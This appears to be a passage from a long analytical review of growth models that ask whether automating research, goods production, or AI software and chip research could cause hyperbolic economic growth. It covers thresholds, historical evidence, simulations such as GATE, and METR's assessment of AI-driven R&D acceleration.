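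Today's economy fails the same test even if σ is 1 in both sectors, because capital's share of 0.4 gives a ratio of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, instead of the required 3. Capital's share would have to reach 0.75 in both sectors. Davidson thinks current trends are unlikely to raise it that far within a couple of decades but could do so by the end of the century. He gives this tipping point limited weight because it disappears if σ is anything other than 1.

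### Where the model comes from, and a repaired proof

Davidson added the fixed input to the two-sector model that Aghion, Jones and Jones presented in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2017 working paper that became a book chapter in 2019. They examined when AI could cause a "singularity" and distinguished two meanings of the word. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date. A Type II explosion is hyperbolic growth.

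In Aghion and colleagues' single-sector examples, automating goods production gives a Type I explosion if technology improves at a constant rate, and automating research gives a Type II explosion if r is above 1, as already derived. In another example, machines and people share the work in both sectors and σ is 1. Aghion and colleagues interpret capital's exponent in each sector as the fraction of tasks that machines do, so a Type II explosion can occur while people still do some of the work.

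Their illustration assumes that machines do half the tasks in each sector, which makes hyperbolic growth look easier to reach than it is. It also sets β at 0.5. If technology enters production as it does here, that value means a 1% improvement in technology leads to a further 2%. With β at 3, it leads to only 0.33%, so each round of improvement is smaller than the last.

The derivation above assumes that capital keeps pace with output. This is true when growth is steady, but capital falls behind when growth accelerates, so this example needs a separate proof. The published proof contained a wrong step, which Trammell found and corrected. Jones (2026) later published a shorter proof, written by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro in response to his question, in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*.

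The new proof avoids the shortcut by tracking two other quantities, k = K^(1−a) and q = A^β. In the notation used here, and leaving out depreciation and constants, the equations become

change in k per year is proportional to q^(1/β)

change in q per year is proportional to k^(λb/(1−a))

Each quantity drives the other, and the product of the two exponents, b·r/(1 − a), measures how much one round of this feedback amplifies an improvement. If the product is above 1, successive doublings take less and less time, and infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. For example, if the first doubling takes 20 years and each later one takes nine tenths as long as the one before, all of them together take 200 years. Depreciation slows the process but doesn't change the threshold, because investment eventually outgrows depreciation.

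The shortcut gives the right threshold but greatly exaggerates how quickly growth accelerates, because capital adjusts slowly. If growth and depreciation stayed near today's rates, capital would take about 170 years to complete half of the 20% rise that follows a 1% improvement in technology. With a and b at 0.95, λ at 1 and β at 3, the shortcut implies that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 74%. In the exact solution, each doubling raises it by only 12% once growth is well above the depreciation rate. An economy can therefore exceed the threshold by a wide margin and still accelerate gradually.

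### The argument from increasing returns

Erdil and Besiroglu reach a similar condition by a route that makes the reason for it easier to see. In their version, output is A·K^a, and investment pays for research directly, with no fixed input in research. That amounts to setting b at 1, so the condition is

r + a > 1

The two terms measure how much output rises with research input and capital, both of which investment can increase. A 1% increase in research input eventually raises technology, and therefore output, by r%. A 1% increase in capital raises output by a%. If r + a is greater than 1, increasing both inputs by 1% raises output by more than 1%. Investing the larger output then increases both inputs by more than 1% in the next round.

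If copying a factory required nothing in fixed supply, a would be 1 and the sum would be 1.32 at Erdil and Besiroglu's preferred r of 0.32. They find that a can be as low as 0.68 before the result fails. This threshold is lower than the 0.75 derived above mainly because their research sector needs no land or other fixed input. They consider the argument relatively strong, but would be less confident if institutions, rather than the number of people or machines at work, were the fundamental cause of growth.

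### Search limits

Aghion and colleagues argue that growth may be limited even if machines do all the research, because ideas may be getting harder to find. One possible reason is that knowledge has accumulated beyond what any one person can master, and AI might overcome that limit. The other is that researchers find the easiest ideas first, which would hold back machine researchers as well.

Davidson points out that people still make the goods in the calculation accompanying this objection. Growth then slows if β, which measures how hard ideas are to find, is above 1, as it is in most estimates for the whole economy. Once machines also make the goods, the objection holds only if β is about six times its value in the US data.

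That could happen eventually. Trammell and Korinek note that if the number of possible technologies is finite, β must rise without limit as researchers exhaust them. Davidson adds that growth could still be fast after technology reached its ceiling, because machines would keep multiplying. With a fixed input, though, that growth would eventually stop.

### If natural resources become the bottleneck

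All these thresholds are based on a constant share for fixed inputs. If fixed inputs are gross complements to everything else, their share rises as the number of machines grows, and the condition becomes harder to meet.

In Trammell and Korinek's analysis, long-run output is Z·W, where Z is again the output that technology can get from each unit of resources. Output and capital are therefore both proportional to technology, as they are when machines do only the research, so the condition is again b·r > 1. With r at 1/3, growth eventually slows even though machines do everything. A larger population would no longer help either, because labour is no longer the bottleneck.

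However, growth first accelerates until the resource share rises enough to reverse the condition b·r > 1 − a. If r is 1/3 and the resource share is the same in both sectors, this happens at a share of 25%. The table shows how much machines can multiply, relative to resources, as the share rises from 5% to 25%.

| σ between resources and everything else | Increase in machines | Years this takes at 30% growth |
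|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 times | 7 |
| 0.8 | 1,600 times | 28 |
| 0.9 | 16 million times | 63 |

If σ is 0.9, the exception hardly matters, because physical limits would probably come first, but if σ is 0.5, the acceleration could end before growth became explosive. However, the increases in the table are relative to the resources in use, which can expand too. If energy were the only scarce resource, capturing 1% of the Earth's sunlight would increase the supply fiftyfold, which would let machines multiply about 300-fold even with σ at 0.5. At 30% growth a year, that multiplication would take 22 years.

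Improvements in Z would extend the acceleration, but they may be hard to find. Aghion and colleagues contrast computers, whose speed has risen about 100-billion-fold since the Second World War, with power plants, which have become only modestly more efficient and face thermodynamic limits. In their view, growth ultimately depends on progress in whatever is essential and hard to improve, rather than on what people or machines do best.

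### Did the same loop drive growth before 1880?

No economy has automated all its work, so there is no direct test of the result. The closest historical parallel is the period before about 1880, when higher output led to more people rather than more machines. Trammell and Korinek point out that the same equations describe that period if L replaces K. In Michael Kremer's 1993 model, population grows until income per person falls back to a fixed level, so population is proportional to output. If people are the only input to research, r again has to exceed land's share of production.

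Such models predict acceleration by a thin margin at best with the modern estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find, though Davidson writes that they predict it "comfortably". If land's share was one third, an r of 0.32 is slightly too low for acceleration, while the values of 0.7 and above implied by David Roodman's long-run growth curve are high enough. An automated economy has a larger margin at the same r, because land and other natural resources now have a much smaller share than land did in a farming economy.

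Kremer's comparison of isolated regions (Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island) supports one link in the feedback loop, from larger populations to more technology. The regions' ranking by early population exactly matched their ranking by later technology, which had a 1 in 120 probability of happening by chance. But the regions also differed in other ways, and the comparison shows only a correlation, not whether the feedback was strong enough for growth to accelerate.

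World output offers a more direct test, because the model predicts that growth accelerates gradually over thousands of years. Roodman's curve has that shape and fits the data fairly well. When he moved the data points to the top and bottom of their uncertainty ranges, the predicted date of explosive growth changed by less than five years. Davidson points out that this shows the forecast is robust but doesn't show that the explanation is. The true growth rate might have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600 CE, in which case the loop would have little historical support.

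The end of the acceleration is better documented. The growth rate of world output stopped rising in the middle of the twentieth century, when population growth was slowing in many countries. Growth at the technological frontier had stopped rising earlier. Roodman's model, which assumes that higher output still leads to more people, predicts faster growth than the world has had since 1970.

Davidson argues that the current slowdown differs from earlier ones, which ended with growth accelerating again. World output grew only 1.7-fold during the slowdown from 200 BCE to 1000 CE, but it grew 5.4-fold between 1970 and 2020 without accelerating. This suggests a lasting cause rather than bad luck.

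Growth may have stopped accelerating because birth rates fell or because ideas became harder to find. Davidson favours the first explanation because, in models without capital, growth accelerates only while population responds to output, for any β between about 0.5 and 3. Adding capital weakens this argument somewhat, because growth then keeps accelerating despite falling birth rates unless β is above 0.67.

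Estimates from Roodman's model fall on both sides of that line. The model implies that growth should have kept accelerating after birth rates fell if it is fitted to data from 10,000 BCE onwards, but that the acceleration should have stopped, as it did, if it is fitted to data from 1000 CE onwards. Davidson suggests that fitting the model to the longer series may wrongly attribute the effects of one-off changes, such as better institutions for research and business, to a permanently high return to research.

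Erdil and Besiroglu add a third prediction, which also fits the record: the fastest sustained growth should be close to the fastest population growth, or about 3% a year. The main difference between the historical loop and an automated one is that machines can multiply much faster than this, while people could not, however strong the feedback was.

### The rival reading of the Industrial Revolution

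Most research on very long-run growth favours the rival view that growth rose in a single step around the Industrial Revolution. A gradual step, lasting from about 1500 to 1900, could produce data much like those from a feedback loop. Roodman's own model fails to predict how fast growth rose around the Industrial Revolution, which is some evidence for the single-step view.

If growth rose in steps, the historical record no longer supports the prediction for an automated economy, which then depends on the equations and on modern estimates of r. Even so, a growth rate that has stepped up before could do so again. In 2000, Robin Hanson described two such steps, the beginning of farming and the Industrial Revolution, and tentatively predicted a third by 2100, after which output would double every two weeks or less. Davidson warns that so few examples are a poor basis for forecasting the next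 one.

Davidson concludes that the feedback loop probably played an important part in history, alongside other factors, which seems fair given the mixed evidence. The stronger reason to take the result seriously is that estimates of r are far above the threshold when fixed inputs have a small, stable share.

### The four cases

The table assumes that σ is below 1 where people do the work and above 1 where machines do, that fixed inputs have a constant 5% share in any sector that machines run, and that r is 1/3.

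| | People do the research | Machines do the research |
|---|---|---|
| People make the goods | Growth settles at a steady rate set by population growth. With a constant population, it slows towards zero. | Hyperbolic growth requires b·r > 1, so r must exceed 1.05. At 1/3, growth surges and then falls back to a steady rate set by population growth. |
| Machines make the goods | Output grows at 20 × g_A in the long run, or 6.7% a year if the number of researchers grows by 1%. Without fixed inputs, growth keeps accelerating as long as technology improves. | Hyperbolic growth requires b·r > 1 − a, so r must exceed 0.053. At 1/3, growth is hyperbolic until physical limits or scarce resources intervene. |

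## Automating only software and chip research

The four cases treat idea discovery as one activity, with r at about 1/3. AI companies, however, are automating their own research first, and returns to research have been much higher in software and chips than in the whole economy. Better software and chips also speed up research directly by increasing the number of machine researchers. Automating software and chip research might therefore be enough for growth to keep accelerating, even though it is a small part of all research.

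In the National Bureau of Economic Research paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek calculated how much automation explosive growth would take. They use "explosive" to mean super-exponential, whether or not growth exceeds 30% a year.

### How the sectors feed one another

The economy has one sector that makes goods and three that do research: on AI software, on chips, and on everything else. In each sector, machines do a fraction f of the tasks that workers used to do. The general model is an "innovation network", in which progress in one research sector can make research in the others more productive. In the simple version, this happens through the supply of AI labour, which is

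software efficiency × computing per dollar × dollars spent on computing

Software research raises the first term, chip research raises the second, and a larger economy can afford more of the third. Each term therefore has its own feedback loop, and the three loops reinforce one another.

Suppose AI labour rises by 1%. If machines do a fraction f_S of the tasks in software research, research input rises by f_S per cent, and software eventually improves by f_S/β_S per cent. (λ is 1 throughout, so 1/β is r.) Chips improve in the same way. Output rises both because machines do some of the work in goods production and because general technology improves. As in the earlier Cobb–Douglas case, each 1% improvement in general technology raises output by 1/(1 − κ) per cent once capital has caught up.

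| Where machines work | Further rise in AI labour from a 1% rise | With the paper's values |
|---|---|---|
| Goods production | f_Y | 1 × f_Y |
| Software research | f_S/β_S | 1 × f_S |
| Chip research | f_H/β_H | 5 × f_H |
| All other research | f_A/((1 − κ)β_A) | 0.54 × f_A |

Growth accelerates if these effects add up to more than the original 1%:

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1 − κ)β_A) > 1

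The last column uses a κ of 0.4 and a β of about 1 for software, 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for other research. The β for chips is Bloom and colleagues' estimate for transistors per chip, and the β for other research is their estimate for the US economy.

### The thresholds

| Where machines do some of the tasks | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|
| All four sectors equally | 13% |
| Software and chip research | 17% |
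| Chip research alone | 20% |
| Software research alone | 100%, exactly at the edge |
| Goods production and other research, but not software or chips | 65% |
| Other research alone | Not enough even at 100% |

These shares are far below the full automation the earlier cases required, mainly because σ between tasks is 1, so people never become a bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues also study σ below 1 and find that growth can still explode if machines take over new tasks fast enough.

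Growth responds slowly to automation at first and then very sharply. If machines do 4% of tasks in every sector, the four effects add up to 0.3, so a 1% rise in AI labour eventually becomes about 1.4%. At 12%, they add up to 0.9, and the same rise becomes about 10%. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports that long-run growth doubles at 8% automation, which is most of the way to the threshold.

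The column also says that automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating one in goods production. The condition above gives a ratio of five for goods production and about nine for other research, so the column's figure is closer to the ratio for other research.

Leaving out land and other fixed inputs hardly matters here. If they had a 5% share of goods production, the weight on f_Y would fall from 1 to 0.92, and the first threshold would still round to 13%.

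### How much depends on chips

Chip research supplies five of the 7.5 points of feedback available if machines did everything. Without the terms for software and chips, the threshold rises from 13% to 65%. The surprising part of the result therefore depends largely on a β of 0.2, which comes from transistor counts between 1971 and 2014. That estimate varies with the measure of progress and with whose research is counted.

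| Measure of chip progress and research | r for chips | All sectors | Software and chips | Chips alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors, research definition that gives the highest r | 7.3 | 10% | 12% | 14% |
| Transistors, main estimate | 5 | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| Productivity of chip manufacturers | 3.3 | 17% | 23% | 30% |
| Transistors, Intel's research only | 2.6 | 19% | 28% | 38% |

All these thresholds are still low. A more serious problem is that the chip industry's own research may not account for all of its progress. Chipmakers rely on lenses, lasers, chemicals and precision machinery, and some of the ideas behind these came from research in other industries. If half of the progress in chips came from outside research, the chip industry's own r would be 2.5 instead of 5.

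The effect on the thresholds depends on whether that outside help would speed up too. The next table considers two possibilities. In one, ideas from other industries keep arriving at their old pace whatever happens. In the other, they arrive faster as general technology improves faster. (The calculation assumes that transistor counts grew by 35% a year and general technology by 1.5%.)

| Share of chip progress from other industries | Chips alone | Software and chips | All sectors, outside help unchanged | All sectors, outside help speeds up |
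|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 17% | 13% | 13% |
| Half | 40% | 29% | 20% | 11% |
| Three quarters | 80% | 44% | 26% | 11% |

Spillovers from other industries are thus a strong objection to the idea that automating a little chip research would be enough, but a much weaker one to the 13% figure, because machines that worked in every sector would also speed up the research that chipmakers borrow from. In that case the threshold even falls slightly, because general research effort grew more slowly than chip research effort, so the calculation attributes more progress to each researcher. That last result is not very reliable, since it uses US productivity to measure progress in optics and chemistry.

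Past progress in chips may also be a poor guide to future progress, because transistors cannot shrink forever. A fall in r after 2014 would raise every threshold in the chip columns.

### From better AI to higher output

Passing the threshold in software and chip research makes the supply of AI labour explode, but it doesn't by itself make output explode. If machines did no work in goods production or general research, all the extra AI labour would go into making more AI labour. Apart from the computing industry's own sales, world output would grow no faster than before.

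How much output rises depends on the share of tasks that machines do outside software and chip research. If machines do 5% of the tasks in goods production and general research, each 1% rise in AI labour eventually raises output by 0.05 × 1.54, or 0.077%. For output to grow by 30% a year from this source alone, AI labour would have to grow about 30-fold every year. If machines did 20% of the tasks, AI labour would have to grow only 2.3-fold a year.

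The second requirement looks suspiciously easy to meet, given that the world's AI computing capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year. This is again because σ = 1, which makes a billion times more AI labour in a fifth of all tasks enormously valuable, even if the number of people working on the other four fifths stays the same. The model's conclusion about which research matters most is therefore more convincing than its output figures.

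### Software alone

Chips take years to design and manufacture, but a company can deploy better software almost at once. Many forecasts therefore focus on the software loop, with the number of chips fixed. If machines do all the software research, research input is proportional to software efficiency, and progress accelerates when r is above 1. At Davidson and colleagues' value of exactly 1, each doubling of efficiency takes as long as the one before.

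Even slightly higher values of r would change the result. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation. But those estimates are very uncertain, and other published estimates are lower, including Erdil and colleagues' 0.83 for the chess engine.

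Limited computing power for experiments could stop the software loop even if r were high. Researchers test new ideas by training models, and Chan and colleagues report that a software-only explosion appears impossible if these tests must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they must. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at large scale, but developers already extrapolate successfully from very small models, and research could find better ways to extrapolate.

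Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimated how likely each loop is to sustain acceleration by itself after full automation. Their estimates appear in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a rough research note for Forethought, where Davidson works.

| Feedback loop | Their view of r | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Around 1, possibly slightly higher | 50% |
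| Chip technology | Comfortably above 1 | 65% |
| Chip production, including robots that build factories | Robustly above 1 | 80% |
| Software and chip technology together | Sum of the two | 75% |
| All three together | Sum of the three | 90% |

Adding up the values of r applies the condition above with every f set to 1. The percentages are judgements, and they leave out regulation and any other human decision to slow down. The loops are also correlated. For example, if extra computing power stopped making AI more intelligent, both chip loops would weaken.

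The reasoning behind the 65% includes a correction that raises the earlier thresholds. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill start from an r of about 5 for chips, but assume that human thinking makes up only 60% of the inputs to chip research, and equipment and materials the rest. If machines replaced the people, r would then be about 3. Using 3 in the condition raises the threshold for chip research alone from 20% to 33%, and for software and chips together from 17% to 25%.

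They then double the estimate from 3 to 6, because better chips let companies both run more copies of a model and train a more capable one. They lower it to about 4 because ideas get harder to find, and then lower it further to account for the physical limits of current chips. These adjustments are rough, but only a large error would bring r for chips below 1, whereas a small error would be enough for software.

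### Better machines or more of them

All these calculations treat research input as a quantity, so enough copies of a mediocre AI system can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, thinks this is implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He separates progress in efficiency from progress in capability. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing on tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all.

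Tadepalli finds that a software explosion needs improvements in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing has to cover more and more tasks, and the machine workforce never grows.

To test the first requirement, he divides the growth of efficiency by the growth of research input. Efficiency has been rising about 2.5-fold a year, and he puts the growth in AI companies' research staff at about 2.4-fold a year. In continuous growth rates, the ratio is

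0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

This is an r for software, and it is again almost exactly at the edge.

The second requirement concerns the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research. If people have to do a share h of the tasks, then even unlimited machine labour cannot raise research output above a level proportional to

h^(−1/(1−σ))

With σ between tasks at 0.61, halving the human share h raises this ceiling about sixfold. No one has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers h from the length of task that AI can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this "time horizon" by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more computing power. He estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. At these rates,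 software progress alone raises the ceiling roughly 20-fold a year. The ceiling's growth rate is then 3.45 times that of research input, far above the required ratio of 1.

When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within the range of published evidence, both requirements were met in 49% of simulations. In another 37%, only the efficiency requirement was not met. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability, since the input ranges are wide, the data are noisy, and research staff and efficiency were measured over different periods. The finding that efficiency is the tighter limit is more robust, because efficiency was the lower of the two ratios in 80% of simulations.

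Two omissions affect the efficiency estimate in opposite directions. The model leaves out the computing power used for experiments, so its estimate of researchers' contribution may include gains that came from running more experiments. It also leaves out the possibility that AI becomes better than the best people at choosing what to work on, except as a gain in efficiency.

### Why progress might accelerate without reaching infinity

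When r is above 1, the equations predict hyperbolic growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this prediction comes partly from treating feedback as continuous. Each round of the loop actually takes time, which he calls the generation time, because a company has to design a model, train it and put it to work before the model can help develop its successor.

Infinitely many rounds of improvement fit into a finite period only if the time per round falls towards zero quickly enough. Suppose AI designs faster chips, and each new generation of chips doubles the speed at which AI works. If the first round takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and the infinite series takes four years in total. If every round takes at least a month, at most 12 fit into a year, so the total improvement that year is finite however much each round achieves.

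Ord expects such a minimum to exist. Some rounds, such as rewriting the software tools around a model, take seconds, but he thinks these would soon stop producing improvements if the model stayed the same. Training runs can take three months or more. He considers it plausible that AI progress would speed up as machines took over the research, settle at a new and much faster exponential rate, and eventually level off.

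A minimum generation time makes hyperbolic growth less likely, but it is little reason to doubt growth of 30% a year. If each generation took three months and doubled AI's efficiency, efficiency would still rise 16-fold a year. The minimum matters more for chips because new factories take years to build.

Ord also shows that the measured speed of progress depends on the scale used. Chess programs improve in a roughly straight line on the usual rating scale, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The time horizon in Tadepalli's calculation has a similar weakness. It resembles the average time between failures, so it could rise to infinity if AI became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if it still lacked abilities that research needs, such as creativity or learning on the job.

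### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The best direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is based on 11 weeks of access to a single AI developer, including internal data on model performance, computing and staff, and about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025.

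Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on an index that combines many tests, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The result also depends on how the index is scaled, since "twice as fast" means twice as many index points a year.

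METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because, METR says, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

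People can also cause an acceleration by finding a better method. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links an earlier speed-up to the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, and to heavier use of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI did not find that speed-up in one of the four measures it examined, a coding test that allows few attempts and no outside tools. Progress may therefore have been fastest on the kinds of tasks developers were training for.

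Even if AI caused most of the doubling at Anthropic, r for software could still be below 1. The speed-up could be a temporary surge, as in the earlier case where machines did all the research. Progress would show that the loop can sustain itself only if it kept accelerating while the numbers of researchers and chips stayed the same, but both have been growing fast. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, which would help separate the effect of AI from the effects of adding researchers and chips.

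The share of research that machines do is easier to observe, and it is rising quickly. Anthropic reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If that figure were f_S for the whole software sector, software would contribute 0.26 toward the total of 1 that the condition requires, and machines would need to do only about 15% of chip research to make up the rest. But Anthropic is one company at the frontier, and work that AI completes under supervision is not quite the same as work that no longer needs people. The calculation also uses the model's two most generous assumptions, a σ of 1 and an r of 5 for chips.

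## How soon 30% growth would follow

The conditions derived so far determine whether growth accelerates, but not how soon it reaches 30%. If machines do everything and b·r exceeds 1 − a, growth could pass 30% within a few years or only after centuries.

### A rule for the wait

When machines do all the work in both sectors and capital keeps pace with output, g_A is proportional to A^ε, where

ε = λb/(1 − a) − β

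A 1% improvement in technology therefore raises its growth rate by ε per cent. Since technology improves by g_A a year, g_A itself grows at a rate of ε·g_A, which gives

change in g_A per year = ε · g_A²

This means that 1/g_A falls by ε every year, so the time it takes to go from a growth rate g0 to a higher rate g1 is

time = (1/g0 − 1/g1) / ε

If a and b are 0.9, λ is 1 and β is 3, ε is 9 − 3 = 6. Output then grows ten times as fast as technology, so 30% growth requires g_A to reach 3%. If g_A starts at 1%, that takes (100 − 33.3)/6, or about 11 years. If it starts at 0.5%, it takes about 28 years, because most of the wait comes early, when progress is slow.

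The rule also gives λ a job it didn't have before. Since β is λ/r, ε can be written as

ε = λ · (b/(1 − a) − 1/r)

The sign of ε depends on r, but its size also depends on λ. Halving λ while r stays at 1/3 doubles the wait for 30% growth from 11 years to 22, without changing the condition for hyperbolic growth. US data provide almost no information about λ, so they are a poor guide to timing.

A bigger problem is that capital lags behind technology when growth accelerates. In the example, the rule holds only if output grows by 10% a year from the first day. The next table compares the rule with a simulation that starts from the same figures as the earlier examples (output at one third of the capital stock, 25% saving, 5% depreciation and technology improving by 1% a year). With these figures, output grows by about 4% a year at first.

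| Fixed inputs' share in both sectors | ε | Years to 30% growth by the rule | Years if the economy has to build the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 2 | 80 |
| 10% | 6 | 11 | 107 |
| 20% | 1 | 83 | More than 300 |
| 25% | 0 | Never | Never |

Accumulating capital takes most of the time. After output growth passes 10%, the simulated economy in the second row still takes about 40 years to reach 30%.

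### Where the economy starts

The long waits in the last column rest on the assumption that automation changes nothing on the day it arrives, which is too pessimistic. Research input could jump, and so could output per unit of capital if machine workers are cheap. The following simulations keep fixed inputs at 10% and λ at 1.

| What happens on arrival | Output growth at the start | Years to 30% growth | Rise in output by then |
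|---|---|---|---|
| No jump | 4% | 107 | About 60,000 times |
| Research input rises tenfold | 13% | 44 | About 1,400 times |
| Research input rises tenfold and output per unit of capital doubles | 20% | 13 | About 20 times |

All three economies have the same ε, so the size of the initial jump evidently affects the date far more than the margin by which the economy passes the test for hyperbolic growth. If machine workers were cheap enough to raise yearly output to 1.5 times the capital stock, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's first calculation, growth would reach 30% immediately.

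### The objection about infinite output

The equations that give these dates also predict infinite output, which the simple rule puts less than six years after growth passes 30%. Some critics think this discredits the whole approach.

Like Davidson, Ord regards such models as useful within a limited range. Exponential growth cannot continue forever either, and usually turns out to be the start of an S-shaped curve, but people still use exponential models for the early part. A hyperbola may fit for a shorter time than an exponential but over just as wide a range of values, because so much of its growth comes near the end. Physicists treat an infinity in a model as a sign that the model leaves out some effect that must take over before that point.

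That is a good defence of the method, but it protects a forecast only if the model still holds when growth reaches 30%, and the last column of the table shows that this varies. The objection is serious for slow paths. An economy with no initial jump would first have to become about 60,000 times larger, so it would run out of sunlight before its growth became explosive, unless it needed far less energy per unit of output. The objection is weak for fast paths such as the 13-year case, where output has risen only 20-fold by the time growth reaches 30%.

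### Two detailed simulations

Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, whose network model gave the thresholds for software and chip research, also simulated how soon the explosion would come. It comes in about six years if machines do all software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else.

The result depends heavily on chips. When r for software is exactly 1, the growth rate of software is proportional to the computing power in use, so progress speeds up only as companies add or improve chips. In the simple version of the model, spending on computing rises in step with output, and companies get chips as soon as they pay for them. Growth in world output would also reach 30% late, because it still requires AI labour to grow about 30-fold a year, which happens only near the very end of the path.

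Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, includes more obstacles to rapid growth. Investment buys computing power, which lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Growth therefore speeds up before automation is complete. In the first results, growth was 2 to 20 times the usual rate of about 3% over roughly a decade.

There is no fixed saving rate in GATE. An imaginary planner, who by default knows in advance that AI will eventually be able to do every task, chooses investment to make people as well off as possible over time. Expanding quickly is expensive. For ordinary capital, the cost of adding an amount I to a stock K is

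I + (a_K · I²)/(2K)

where a_K is an adjustment time in years. If a_K is one year, adding 35% to the stock in a year, enough for 30% growth after depreciation, costs 17.5% more than it would without the friction. At that value, spending a sum equal to the whole stock in one year would waste 27% of the money. (Epoch AI's documentation gives the loss as around 70%, which seems to be the share that gets through.)

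Costs rise much more steeply for chips. With the default settings, adding as much computing power in a year as already exists costs ten times the normal price. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year, and by the same formula that pace would cost about 21 times the normal price. The default penalty looks too high for the recent past, though chipmakers may find expansion harder once they can no longer divert factories from other products. GATE also assumes severe crowding in chip research. λ is 0.14, so ten times the spending makes progress only 38% faster, even though r is 5.2.

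Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the model's default settings, growth can exceed 20% when AI can do 30% of tasks and passes 30% when it can do roughly 50–70%. They then added three frictions: developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure how far automation can go, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. With these frictions, growth was 12% at 40% automation and became explosive only around full automation. The result depends on how strongly the remaining human tasks hold back the automated ones, and a simulation by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti gives a much slower path.

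The dates GATE predicts are less believable than its link between automation and growth. With the default settings, growth reaches 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. The model's planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, whereas actual spending in 2024 was around $200 billion, according to the documentation. Adding the first two frictions lowers the planner's share only from 24% to 15%. Potlogea and Ho think the gap may mean that the world is investing too little, but they admit that investors may be accounting for something the model omits. One such omission could be the need for robots, since GATE assumes that software can replace workers in physical jobs without extra equipment.

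GATE's growth estimates are too low because the model holds general technology constant, so AI never speeds up research outside software and chips. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, explains that including such research would often produce hyperbolic growth, and the model's planner cannot sensibly evaluate a future with unlimited consumption. The infinite-output objection therefore doesn't apply to GATE, whose growth comes from a larger workforce of machines.

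### Building, testing and permission

Construction is the most obvious delay that the simple growth equations leave out. Erdil and Besiroglu modelled it by letting actual investment trail behind saving. Leaving out depreciation, their equations imply that growth at a rate g, with an average lag of T years, requires

s·A = g · (1 + g·T)

where s is the saving rate and A is yearly output per unit of capital. With a two-year lag, the requirement rises by 6% at 3% growth but by 60% at 30% growth. An economy whose yearly output is 1.5 times its capital would have to save 32% of its income instead of 20%. Two years is realistic for chips, since a survey of 635 factory projects cited in Epoch AI's documentation found that construction took between 1.6 and 2.2 years, depending on the region.

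Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that they can safely ignore this effect, given how uncertain their other figures are. That somewhat understates the effect, because in their own example the lag cuts growth by nearly 40%, from 45% to 28%. They also point out that China sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached 15%, so 30% would be only double a rate already achieved. But China was installing kinds of machinery that other countries had already developed, which is easier than inventing and building at the same time.

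Some experiments cannot be hurried either. Testing whether a machine lasts five years takes five years unless researchers find a reliable substitute. Erdil and Besiroglu don't assign this delay a separate probability. The delay may matter less if machines also make the goods, because technology doesn't have to advance very fast. In the simulations with a 10% fixed share, technology is improving by about 6% a year when output growth reaches 30%. In the long run, 3% a year would be enough, which is about twice the postwar US rate. Slow experiments cast more doubt on forecasts that require research to become hundreds of times faster.

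Regulation could stop growth from becoming explosive without stopping automation. Suppose full automation would eventually raise output 10,000-fold. That would take 35 years at 30% growth a year, so growth would stay below 30% if the rise were spread evenly over a longer period. Over 80 years, growth would be about 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think the technical difficulty of automating the hardest tasks could stretch the transition to 30 or 40 years at most. If so, rules that added another decade or two might keep growth below 30%, unless most of the growth came near the end.

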